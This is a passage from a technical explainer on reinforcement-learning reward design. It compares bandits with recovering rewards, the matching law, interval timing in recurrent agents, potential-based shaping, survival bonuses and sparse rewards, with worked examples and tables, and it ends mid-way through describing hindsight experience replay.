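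*Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2021) dropped the assumption of concavity and guaranteed a quarter of the optimum when the program plays one arm at a time. Papadigenopoulos and colleagues raised the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, over a long run. Their algorithm first solves an easier problem that ignores clashes between arms. In the solution, each arm, with at most one exception, has a single ideal gap between plays. The algorithm then treats these gaps as cooldowns and interleaves the arms so that few plays are lost to clashes. When the payoffs are unknown, it first estimates them and then commits to a plan.

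In *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) study phone prompts that encourage people to move more. Frequent prompts lose their effect, and a pause partly restores it. Their algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. They prove that its regret, the total reward lost compared with a planner who knows the true parameters, grows no faster than the number of rounds to the power 3/4. The bound on regret per round therefore halves when the number of rounds increases sixteenfold. The proof assumes that the form in which the effect fades and recovers is known. On data from two trials, one on physical activity and one on treatment for bipolar disorder, the algorithm had lower regret than existing methods.

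Unlike standard bandit algorithms, these methods all account for how a play now affects later payoffs. *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge* (2026) uses the usual definition of regret, which compares what the program earned in each round with what another action would have earned in that round, assuming later rounds stay the same. On the matched interval schedule of the last section, a press would be worth 0.1 by this measure, ten times its net gain of 0.01.

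### When learning ends in matching

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that animals divide their choices among options in proportion to the rewards they get from each, a pattern now called the matching law. A pigeon that gets two thirds of its food from the left key makes two thirds of its pecks there. Equivalently, every option the animal uses pays the same average reward per choice. Many species, including fruit flies, behave roughly like this. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues, 2023) tested the flies with two odours whose rewards became available at random and stayed available until collected.

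Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, proved a general result about which learning algorithms end up matching. Suppose a policy chooses option a with probability p_a, and that option pays r_a per choice on average. The average reward R is the sum of p_a × r_a over the options. When a parameter w of the policy changes, R changes for two reasons:

dR/dw = Σ r_a (dp_a/dw) + Σ p_a (dr_a/dw)

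The first sum is the effect of moving choices from one option to another at current payoffs. The second is the effect of those moves on the payoffs. For instance, an option has less time to recharge when the policy chooses it more often. The second sum is zero on ratio schedules.

Sakai and Fukai proved that an algorithm will match if it omits the second sum and settles where the first is zero. If shifting choices from one option to another never changes the first sum, all the options in use must yield the same reward per choice. The theorem assumes discrete time steps, a fixed and finite set of options, a numerical reward at each step, and parameters that can move the choice probabilities in any direction. This simple form also assumes that each choice is independent of earlier ones.

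In their example, option 1 always pays 1 if the learner chose option 2 last time and pays nothing if it chose option 1, so it recharges after one step of rest. Option 2 pays 0.4 on average after another choice of option 2 and 0.2 after option 1. If the policy chooses option 1 with probability p, the average payoffs are

r₁ = 1 − p and r₂ = 0.4 − 0.2p

The two options give equal average rewards per choice when p is 0.75, so a matching policy earns 0.25 per choice. The best fixed probability, p = 0.25, earns 0.45. A policy that alternates between the options earns 1 and 0.2 in turn, an average of 0.6.

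In simulations of this task, an actor-critic learner and three other algorithms all settled at matching. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each option and converts the estimates into choice probabilities, did not. When set to strongly favor the option with the higher estimate, it ended up choosing only option 2, which earns 0.4 under the task's payoffs, considerably more than matching.

Loewenstein and Seung had reached a similar result in 2006 from neuroscience. As Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, restates it, choices follow the matching law if the connections between brain cells change in proportion to the covariance between reward and neural activity. For two options, the reason fits in one line. The covariance between the immediate reward and choosing option 1 is

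p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

Learning stops when the covariance between the present choice and the present reward is zero, which happens only if the learner always chooses one option or both options give the same average reward. A policy gradient is also a covariance, but it normally uses the return, which includes later rewards. Sakai and Fukai make the same distinction in discussing the 2006 result. They say that maximizing reward requires taking into account how earlier choices covary with the present reward, while matching involves only the present choice.

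Computing an exact covariance requires subtracting the average reward perfectly, which a brain cell is unlikely to do. Loewenstein therefore simulated a 10% error in this subtraction on a pair of variable-interval schedules. The strength of a connection then grew steadily instead of levelling off. Once he added a limit on growth, choices stayed close to matching, with a slight shift towards choosing both options equally often. Animals commonly show the same shift, known as undermatching.

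### An interval option against a ratio option

Sakai and Fukai's example is only partly like an interval schedule, because option 2 pays better when the learner repeats it. A cleaner comparison uses the schedules from the last section. Let option 1 be an interval schedule with q = 0.1, so that a reward becomes available ten steps after the last collection on average. Let option 2 be a ratio schedule that pays on a quarter of choices. If the policy chooses option 1 with probability p, that option pays

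u = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9p)

per choice. A matching policy chooses it until u has fallen to 0.25, which happens when p is one third. But an extra choice of option 1 adds only u² to total reward, so the best fixed probability is where u² is 0.25 and u is therefore 0.5. That is at p = 1/9.

The table compares these policies with one that counts the steps since it last chose option 1. In the last column, option 1 is instead a fixed-interval schedule of ten steps.

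| Policy | Reward per step, variable interval | Reward per step, fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio option only | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Matching (interval option on 1/3 of steps) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Best fixed probability (1/9 of steps) | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Best timing (every 9th or every 10th step) | 0.290 | 0.325 |

The matching policy chooses the interval option a third of the time and gets exactly as much reward as a policy that never chooses that option. At the matching point, both options yield a reward of 0.25 per choice, so the average is also 0.25.

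How close a policy gradient comes to matching depends on its discount factor γ. It ends up matching when γ is 0, but when γ is 0.9 it settles on choosing the variable-interval option about 16% of the time and earns 0.276, almost as much as the best fixed probability. A learner that uses ordinary returns can therefore avoid most of the loss from matching, as long as it can estimate those returns well enough.

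When both options are interval schedules, matching earns as much reward as the best fixed choice probability. At that probability, an extra choice of either option adds the same reward, so u₁² = u₂² and therefore u₁ = u₂, which is the matching condition. Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues (2019), in *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*, note that matching is the best probabilistic strategy on such a pair of schedules if the rates stay constant. In their experiment the rates changed without warning, and monkeys collected rewards more efficiently when they departed further from matching. Matching on interval schedules is thus poor evidence that a learner ignores the future, because a learner that maximizes reward with a fixed probability would also match.

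### Memory makes the reward predictable

A policy that can't track time earns at most 0.278 on both the fixed and the variable interval. It chooses option 1 at random moments, so only the average interval matters. A policy with a clock earns more on both, but the gain is much larger on the fixed interval because the policy can choose option 1 exactly when the reward becomes available. On the variable interval, it can only wait until a reward has become likely.

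Sakai and Fukai explain the role of memory in terms of state variables, the information a policy uses to choose. In their two-option task, the last choice determines the average reward from each option. If the policy uses that choice as a state variable, these averages depend only on the task and not on the policy, so the second sum is no longer a problem. With the right state variables, an algorithm of the matching type finds the best policy, unless it gets stuck at a local optimum. They tested this on a task in which reward depended on the current choice and the two before it. An actor-critic that used both earlier choices as state variables reached the highest possible average reward. With one or neither, it obtained less reward than the best policy using the same information.

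Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks as policies, and researchers can test the effect of memory by comparing two main kinds of network. A feedforward network chooses an action from the current observation. A recurrent network also carries an internal state from one step to the next, and it can learn to use this state to track elapsed time.

*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019), a paper from DeepMind, adapted a task used with humans and monkeys. The agent saw two flashes separated by between 0.17 and 1.67 seconds, then had to wait equally long before moving its gaze to a target. It got a reward if its wait was close enough to the interval between the flashes. A recurrent agent learned to do this almost perfectly, even for intervals it had not met in training. Its internal activity rose between the flashes and fell back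 to the starting level during the wait.

The feedforward agent, which had no internal memory, also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately. It moved its gaze along a set path after the first flash and along another after the second, so the position of its gaze indicated how much time had passed. Deverett and colleagues compare this to a study in which rats learned to time an interval by performing a fixed routine of movements. A network without memory can therefore track time if its actions leave traces it can observe.

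### Chronocooked

*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that is much closer to a fixed-interval schedule. The agent moves around a small kitchen, puts an onion in an oven, and earns a reward of 1 by taking out the soup and delivering it. The oven has a hidden timer, and trying to take out the soup too early has no effect. Cooking takes 4 to 24 steps, depending on the version of the task. The episode ends after one delivery, so it reproduces one cycle of a fixed-interval schedule.

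The researchers trained a feedforward network and two kinds of recurrent network, an LSTM and a more biologically inspired design called a CTRNN, each with three sizes of memory. They recorded when an agent began the unbroken run of attempts that ended with it taking out the soup. The feedforward network began almost as soon as the oven was on. The recurrent networks with the two larger memory sizes waited, and they waited longer when the soup took longer to cook. The LSTMs generally started closer to the right moment than the CTRNNs did.

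Both strategies earn the full reward, because checking the oven carries no penalty. The agent only has to be there when the soup is ready, since discounting makes a late delivery worth less. In the two-option example, by contrast, every step spent on an empty interval option gives up a chance of reward elsewhere. The waiting shows that the recurrent networks could track time, but they had no incentive to avoid early checks.

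In a second version of the task, the agent can take out the soup at any time but gets a smaller reward if it does so too early or too late. LSTMs learned to hit the exact step for at least one cooking time, while CTRNNs never did and needed a margin of a few steps. The feedforward network succeeded with a margin, and in one run without it, perhaps by using its own movements to track time. When the task had five cooking times and a margin, 83% of CTRNN runs reached the target score within the training budget, compared with 42% of LSTM runs.

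Memory mattered most in a third task, where the agent had to deliver the soup to one of two counters depending on whether it had cooked for a short or a long time. Repeated checking does not help in this task. The feedforward network always learned to deliver soup, but distinguished the two durations in only 8.3% of successful runs. LSTMs with the two larger memory sizes did so in at least 98%.

### Foraging between patches

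Foraging adds the decision of when to leave a source that is running out. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) placed recurrent agents in a simulated flat world with two patches. An agent received reward at every step it spent inside a patch, but the amount fell by about 1% per step. When the agent entered one patch, the other returned to its full value. The patches changed from white to black as they ran down, so the agent could see how much reward was left.

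The best time to leave a patch follows from the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. A forager should leave when the patch's reward rate falls below the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. Longer journeys lower that average, so the forager should stay longer when patches are far apart.

The researchers trained twelve agents, three at each of four discount factors, and tested them with patches 6 to 12 metres apart. On average, the agents left a patch after about 122 steps, when it was yielding about 30% of its initial reward, and then travelled for about 58 steps. They stayed roughly ten steps longer for each extra metre of distance. On average, they left 15.8 steps later than the theorem prescribes. Agents that discounted the future less came closer to the prescribed leaving time, and most of the overstaying seems to come from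 discounting, which makes an immediate reward count for more than a richer patch several dozen steps away. Humans and other animals also tend to stay too long in computerized versions of the task.

These patches saturate, but they differ from an ordinary interval schedule because each patch refills when the agent enters the other, however long the journey took. An agent would gain nothing by waiting outside both patches. A patch that regrew gradually would be closer to nectar, Perez and Dickinson's example of an interval schedule.

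### How common is this structure?

Reward that replenishes with time appears to be uncommon in current training set-ups, though nobody seems to have measured how common it is. None of the four reward designs in this comparison requires it. They reward progress, a final result or a judged response. A correct answer to a mathematics problem, for example, doesn't earn more reward because the model has waited. When interval structure occurs, it usually comes from the environment, such as a game in which resources regrow, rather than from the rule that assigns reward.

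There is also little research on the subject. Wispinski and colleagues called patch foraging understudied in artificial intelligence, and four years later Pednekar and colleagues described work on interval timing in artificial agents as "limited and scattered". The lack of research is weaker evidence about training, because many games have cooldowns and many software tools have rate limits, even if researchers rarely analyse them as reward schedules. However, a rate limit restricts only how often an agent can use a tool. If the agent's reward depends on whether it finishes the task, extra calls are wasted, but the reward doesn't replenish with time.

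In practice, interval-like rewards are most likely to occur in recommendation and health messaging, because people's interest fades with repetition and recovers with rest. But even in these areas, newsfeeds and music services serve mainly as motivating examples in the bandit papers, and Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from completed trials.

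## Dense shaped rewards

A dense reward, which gives credit at most steps, is usually a sum of several terms, each of which the designer adds to encourage something different. A typical example is the reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Hopper belongs to Gymnasium, a library of standard test tasks that the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the reward at each step is

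1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of squared torques)

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright, and the speed is in metres per second. The last term penalizes energy use. The torques are the twisting forces that the policy applies at the robot's three joints, each between −1 and 1, so the penalty never exceeds 0.003 per step and hardly matters. A step lasts 0.008 seconds, and a full episode has 1,000 steps. Before the energy penalty, a robot that stands still for the whole episode earns 1,000 points, and one that averages 1 metre per second earns 2,000.

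Unlike Hopper, some tasks have a destination, and the true reward often comes only when the agent reaches it. An untrained agent might never get there, so designers add a reward term for progress towards the goal. Engineers call this reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong.

### Paying for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle circled near the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the other half. Slides from Brown University (2024)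 describe a similar failure, in which a soccer robot given a bonus for getting the ball vibrates against it and never tries to score.

In animal-learning terms, the bicycle's bonus was a ratio schedule for approaching the goal, so twice as many circles brought twice as much reward. The reward was tightly contingent on the wrong behaviour, because the agent could keep earning it without reaching the goal.

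Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of progress bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher the closer the situation is to the goal. A step from s to the next situation s′ then earns an additional

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's discount factor. Going forward raises the potential and going back lowers it again, so the learner has to pay for its retreats.

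The proof that this is safe takes a few lines. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the situations in between cancel over any number of steps. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, the bonuses in every complete episode add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever route the learner takes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn a bonus, but that looping can't raise the total.

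Now let Q(s,a) be the expected return after action a in situation s, and V(s) the policy's average return from that situation. Counted from s, the bonuses add −Φ(s) to every return, so with shaping

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The advantage is Q minus V. Both have shifted by the same amount, so every advantage is unchanged. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, not only the best one. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

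Potential-based shaping therefore doesn't make the return depend more closely on the action. It shifts every return from a given situation by the same known amount, so the full return also carries no more information about the action by the measure of Arumugam and colleagues. (Their grid example replaced the original reward with the negative distance to the goal, so the returns themselves changed.) Shaping does change how soon the learner sees the difference between a good and a bad action.

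### A five-step corridor

In a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 5, a learner starts at square 0, moves one square at a time, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching square 5. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential Φ is minus the remaining distance divided by five, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Five steps to the right earn bonuses of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20. Their discounted sum is exactly 1, which is −Φ(s₀).

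Suppose the learner is at square 2. It steps right or left, then heads straight for the goal. The table shows what it earns from each choice with no shaping, with the distance potential, and with a potential equal to the best possible return from each square.

| Potential | Next reward: right | Next reward: left | Return: right | Return: left | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.154 |
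| Minus distance / 5 | 0.240 | −0.120 | 1.410 | 1.256 | 0.154 |
| Best possible return | 0 | −0.154 | 0 | −0.154 | 0.154 |

Without shaping, the next reward is zero for both choices, and the learner has to wait three or five steps for any evidence. With the distance potential, the next rewards for the two choices differ by 0.36, which overstates the real difference of 0.154 but favors the correct choice. In the last row, the next reward equals the advantage under the best policy, so a learner could ignore all later rewards and still choose correctly. In practice, the potential is a guess at the best possible return from each square, since a designer who knew those returns would not need to train anything.

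The corridor has the same problem as the bicycle if each step to the right earns 0.2 and steps to the left carry no penalty. Starting from square 1 with γ at 0.9, a learner that paces between squares 1 and 2 forever earns about 1.05, while one that goes to the goal earns 1.42. With γ at 0.99, pacing earns about 10 and going to the goal earns only 1.76. This kind of bonus is more likely to keep a learner from the goal when the learner discounts future rewards less.

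Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the potential Φ(s) to a Q-learning program's starting estimates leads to the same updates as giving it the shaping bonus, as long as both learners have the same experiences. If their choices depend only on differences between estimates, they also behave identically. A poor potential can therefore hurt learning in the same way as poor starting estimates. Wiewiora warns that when the starting estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task.

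The guarantee also has limits when the potential depends on more than the situation. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues devised a method in 2015 for converting any bonus into potential form, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the converted bonus can change the best policy. Their remedy was to shrink the bonus to zero by the end of training.

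### Does shaping speed up learning?

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested potentials on LavaCrossing, a small grid world in which the agent has to find the only gap in a line of lava. The agent sees just the squares around it. It gets a reward for reaching the goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode with nothing. The researchers trained PPO agents with several kinds of shaping, ten runs for each, and removed the shaping when they measured success. These are the results for agents with a view of 7 × 7 squares:

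| Shaping | Average success rate over training | Early episodes that end in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 23% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 0.45 | 53% |
| Potential from shortest open path | 0.84 | 29% |
| Bonus for getting closer, no charge for retreating | 0.00 | 8% |

The shortest-path potential helped because it leads the agent through the gap. The straight-line potential ignores the lava, and its result did not differ significantly from no shaping. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant here (p = 0.0499) but clearer when the agent saw only 5 × 5 squares, with average success of 0.79 compared with 0.44. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also cite a drone experiment by Zhang and colleagues from the same year, whose reward wasn't exactly potential-based. At 9 metres per second, drones succeeded in 43.75% of flights with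 shortest-path distances and in none with straight-line distances.

In the last row, the bonus used the same straight-line distances as the potential in the second row, yet no agent learned the task. The ten agents that trained with this bonus on a version with a wall instead of lava also failed to learn it. They moved in loops until time ran out and collected 11 to 11.5 points of bonus per episode. The potential added at most 2.5 points in an episode that ran out of time.

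The deaths in lava come from the rule that the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Suppose there is a pit beside square 2 of the corridor. Stepping into it raises the potential from −0.6 to 0 and earns 0.6 immediately, while a step towards the goal earns only 0.24. The full returns are 0.6 for the pit and 1.41 for the step towards the goal, and their difference of 0.81 is the same as without shaping. A learner that considers the full return therefore avoids the pit, but learners with poor early estimates rely mostly on immediate rewards and will at first step into it more often.

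Shaping backfired in a different way on the wall task with the smaller view. All ten agents without shaping learned the task, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned it. This potential gives a small bonus for standing still far from the goal, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted it to penalize standing still. Two of ten new runs still failed, and they did not determine why. They used small grids and one set of training settings, so it is uncertain how often such failures occur elsewhere. But the proof only covers exact expected returns, and agents learn from estimates.

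### Speed and energy

Rewarding forward speed is much closer to a ratio schedule. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page describes a two-legged running robot whose reward is its forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of its squared torques. The robot gets no bonus for staying upright, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds. Before the torque penalty, each metre forward earns 20 points at any speed, so a robot that averages 4 metres per second earns twice as much as one that averages 2. Moving backward loses the points that moving forward earned, so the robot can't gain by pacing back and forth as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

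The energy cost also depends directly on action, without delay or noise, but it grows with the square of the torque. Full torque at all six of the cheetah's joints subtracts 0.6 from the reward per step, and half torque subtracts 0.15. An agent that can't yet move itself forward gets only this cost, so at that stage it does best by keeping still. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* gives an example with another humanoid robot, the OP3, in which the maintainers set the energy and contact costs to zero for early experiments. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) instead adds a penalty on the size of the actions as part of a two-stage curriculum.

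### Survival bonuses

An agent receives a survival bonus at every time step as long as some condition holds. In Hopper, the torso has to stay above 0.7 metres and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page lists a bonus of 5 per step while the torso is between 1 and 2 metres high, plus 1.25 times forward speed, minus penalties for energy and hard contact. In both tasks, the episode ends when the robot fails the condition.

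While the robot is upright, the bonus acts like free food. It lowers the elasticity of reward with respect to speed, but not the slope. At 1 metre per second, the elasticity is 0.5 for Hopper and 0.2 for Humanoid.

The bonus has a strong effect through the risk of a fall. If the robot falls after k steps, a bonus of 1 per step is worth

1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1) = (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 this is 100 − 100γ^k, a constant 100 minus a penalty of 100 discounted to the time of the fall. The steady bonus is therefore equivalent to a single large punishment for falling, which is 500 for Humanoid. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) expresses a constant reward c as a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), which is −100 here. If the bonus were true potential-based shaping, the potential would return to zero at the fall,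 which would add a reward of 100 and leave the best policy unchanged. Real survival bonuses don't include that final reward.

CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, can be rewarded in two ways. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page describes a default reward of 1 for every step, up to 500 steps, and an optional setting that gives 0 for each step and −1 for failure. If the learner discounts future rewards, both versions rank policies in the same order, apart from the effect of the time limit. Without discounting, an early failure is no worse than a late one in the second version.

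The time limit also makes CartPole's reward saturate. If the pole has a 10% chance of falling at each step, the average return is 10, and halving that chance doubles the return to 20. But if the chance is 0.01%, the return is already about 488, and halving the chance raises it by only about 1%. A good policy therefore has little left to gain, as on an interval schedule. But an agent that drops the pole loses the reward for the rest of the episode, whereas an animal on an interval schedule loses almost nothing by pausing briefly.

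A large bonus can make a robot too cautious. Suppose Humanoid can stand still safely for 1,000 steps and earn 5,000 points. Walking at 1 metre per second earns 6.25 points per step but carries a constant risk of falling. Ignoring other penalties, walking earns less on average than standing if the robot falls in more than about 37% of episodes. For Hopper, whose bonus is smaller relative to its reward for speed, the threshold is about 80%.

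### Capped rewards

In the DeepMind Control Suite, another standard set of tasks, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. *dm_control* (2020) explains that many tasks use a function called tolerance, which returns 1 when a quantity is within set bounds. If the designer adds a margin, the value decreases gradually as the quantity moves outside the bounds. *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists a lower bound of 10 metres per second and no upper bound for the suite's running cheetah. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) uses the same bound with a margin of 10 and a linear decrease. If the robot keeps its body level, its reward is a tenth of its speed in metres per second up to 10 metres per second, and 1 at higher speeds.

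Below the cap, this reward is as ratio-like as the uncapped version, but above it the reward saturates completely, so extra speed earns nothing. An interval schedule has a similar curve but bends gradually. The capped reward also differs from an interval schedule in what happens after a rest. A cheetah that alternates between equal periods at 20 metres per second and at a standstill covers as much ground as one that runs steadily at 10, and Gymnasium's uncapped version gives both the same reward for speed. The capped version gives the alternating cheetah only half as much as the steady one, because it can't make up later for the steps it spent standing still.

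*Nested Mixture of Experts* also multiplies its reward terms instead of adding them. The Hopper's reward is a posture score, which is 1 while the torso is high enough, times a speed score, which rises from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 2 metres per second. Standing still therefore earns nothing, whereas in Gymnasium it earns a third as much as hopping at 2 metres per second. A robot that has fallen also earns nothing, whatever its speed.

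Some bounded rewards instead flatten when the error is large. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller that must keep the hot plasma in a fusion device in a set shape. Its reward has three parts, each of which is 1 when the error is zero and 0.1 when the error is 8 centimetres. By the paper's formula, reducing the error from 8 to 7 centimetres adds about 0.04, while reducing it from 1 centimetre to zero adds about 0.18. The same improvement therefore adds more reward when the error is already small, which is the reverse of an interval schedule. But the total depends mostly on the worst of the three parts, so improving a part that is already good adds little.

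### Rewards that language models write

Designers have traditionally chosen such terms and their weights by hand, but language models can now do part of this work. In Gao, Zhang and colleagues' *RF-Agent* (2026), a language model writes a dense reward function, and the results of training with it help the model write the next one. The system uses Monte Carlo tree search to keep a branching record of earlier attempts and select which to develop further. Earlier systems used greedy or evolutionary search, which Gao and colleagues say made poor use of past attempts. They tested *RF-Agent* on 17 control tasks and report strong results. Other work from 2026 includes *RDA*, an agent for reward design, and *MLREF*, which reuses modules of earlier reward functions.

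In these systems, the robot's policy gets a reward at every step, but the language model gets feedback on its reward function only after a training run. Each run takes a lot of compute, so researchers are interested in more efficient search. The language model can also repeat the bicycle designers' mistake of rewarding loops, because the guarantee of Ng and colleagues covers only potential-based terms. Training results will reveal this mistake only if performance on the real task is measured separately from the reward function being tested.

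### Ratio-like, interval-like or neither

The table shows what happens under each term when the learner does twice as much or pauses half the time. The last row gives the one-minute variable-interval schedule at 30 responses a minute for comparison.

| Term | Twice as much action | Pausing half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed, no cap | Reward doubles | Reward halves |
| Speed with a cap, already at the cap | No change | Reward halves |
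| Bonus for approach, no charge for retreat | Reward doubles | Reward halves |
| Survival bonus | No change while upright | No change while upright |
| Energy cost (squared torque) | Cost quadruples | Cost halves |
| Potential-based shaping | Same total | Same total |
| Variable-interval schedule | Reward rises by under 2% | Reward falls by about 3% |

Rewards for uncapped speed and the one-sided approach bonus are ratio-like. A capped speed reward is interval-like only in that effort beyond the cap earns nothing more. The survival bonus comes with time, as interval rewards do, but the learner doesn't collect it by responding, and a single failure can end it. Energy penalties and potential-based shaping fit neither family, because energy penalties penalize acting and shaping only moves the evidence about an action to an earlier step. None of these terms lets reward build up while the learner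 is doing something else.

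## Sparse rewards at the end of an episode

Some designers avoid the risks of shaping by rewarding only the result. A robot arm moving a box, for example, gets a single reward when the box reaches its target and nothing before that, so it cannot keep collecting bonuses without finishing the task.

The closest animal schedule is a fixed ratio, on which most responses also earn nothing. However, every response on a fixed ratio counts towards the number required for a reward, whereas most sparse tasks require particular actions in a particular order, and a single mistake may undo earlier progress or end the attempt.

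### When finishing faster earns more

Faster pressing brings more reward per unit of time on a ratio schedule because the next count starts immediately after each reward. Whether a machine also gains from speed depends on details outside the reward rule. Suppose one policy always reaches the goal on its 20th step and another on its 10th. The table shows each policy's return from one episode.

| Set-up | Goal on 20th step | Goal on 10th step |
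|---|---|---|
| One reward of 1, no discounting | 1 | 1 |
| One reward of 1, γ = 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| One reward of 1, no discounting, limit of 15 steps | 0 | 1 |
| −1 for every step taken, no discounting | −20 | −10 |
| Reward of 1 and back to the start each time, 100-step episode, no discounting | 5 | 10 |

Only the last set-up is a true ratio schedule. In the others, a faster policy also collects more rewards per hour, because training programs usually start a new episode as soon as one ends. But an action's return normally includes only rewards from its own episode, so these restarts create no incentive to finish faster.

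Discounting rewards speed, but not in proportion. If the goal is T steps away, the elasticity of the return with respect to speed is T × ln(1/γ). With γ = 0.98, the elasticity is 0.2 for a goal ten steps away and reaches 1, the value for a ratio schedule, at about 50 steps. A time limit matters only for policies that might reach it.

### Ten choices and one reward

Suppose an episode consists of ten choices between left and right. One of the 1,024 possible sequences earns a reward of 1 at the end, and the others earn nothing. If the first choice is wrong, the chance of reward is 0. If it is right, the other nine must also be right. A random policy gets all nine right with probability (1/2)⁹, or 1/512. A policy that gets each of them right 95% of the time does so with probability 0.95⁹, or about 0.63.

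The reward rule is the same in both cases, but a correct first choice is worth about 320 times as much in the second. The table shows the stages in between.

| Accuracy of each choice | Gain from a right first choice | Episodes per reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002 | 1,024 |
| 60% | 0.010 | 165 |
| 70% | 0.040 | 35 |
| 80% | 0.134 | 9 |
| 90% | 0.387 | 3 |
| 95% | 0.630 | 1.7 |

A random policy has a 38% chance of earning no reward in 1,000 episodes, which would leave it nothing to learn from. The learner needs about 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong first choices for the expected difference in return between them to be twice its standard error, as in the earlier ratio example. Once the later choices are right 95% of the time, it needs only three right and three wrong first choices. If the first choice is still right half the time, the return carries about 0.001 bits of information about that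 choice at the start of training and 0.42 bits once the later choices are 95% right. The task is information-sparse at the start of training, as Arumugam and colleagues define the term.

Learning therefore speeds up as the policy improves. With exact expected returns and a step size of 0.1, a policy gradient needs about 4,000 updates to raise the probability of each of the ten correct choices from 50% to 60%, but only about 1,900 more to reach 95%. A real learner must estimate the returns from samples, which makes early learning even harder.

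Pignatelli and colleagues make the same point using the example of a key. Picking up the key is useful only if the agent later opens a door with it, so an action's influence depends on what the policy does afterwards.

### Sparsity, delay and lack of influence

Delay does not explain why the link is weak in this example. The tenth choice comes immediately before the reward, but under a random policy, making it correctly also raises the average chance of reward from 0 to only 1/512.

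If only the first choice counts, the reward still comes at most once per episode and nine choices late, but a right first choice raises its chance from 0 to 1, even under a random policy. The contingency is therefore as strong as it can be, although the reward is sparse and delayed. A contingency can also be weak without any delay, as when the reward comes immediately after a single choice but only once in every 512 times that the choice is right.

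The other three kinds of weak link don't fit the ten choices either. There is no free reward and no saturation, because being right twice as often on the first choice earns twice as much. Noise would leave the gap in expected return unchanged, but here the gap itself is small, because the learner makes a later mistake after nearly every right first choice and earns nothing.

Pignatelli and colleagues class such cases as a lack of influence rather than as delayed effects. They say an effect may be delayed either because success requires further actions, as with the key and the door, or because the agent's actions in the meantime matter little, as when only the first of the ten choices counts. In the second case, the difficulty is to ignore the irrelevant actions. They trace this case to behavioural psychology, where it is known as delayed reinforcement, and cite a definition by the psychologist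 Lattal.

Most methods of credit assignment favour recent actions. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) criticizes discounting for giving actions close to the reward a stronger signal whether or not they mattered.

Finding the reward is a separate problem from learning from it. Pignatelli and colleagues treat finding it as a problem of exploration, which has to produce some successful episodes, largely by luck in a task like this one. If the learner has enough successes and still doesn't improve, the problem is credit assignment. They describe the number of successes a method needs as an open question.

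### Hindsight experience replay

One remedy makes use of the failures. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. Their method, HER, applies this idea in four steps:

1. The program picks a goal, such as a position for a box, and gives it to the policy along with the current situation.
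2. The policy acts for one episode, and the program stores each step and its reward in a memory called a replay buffer.
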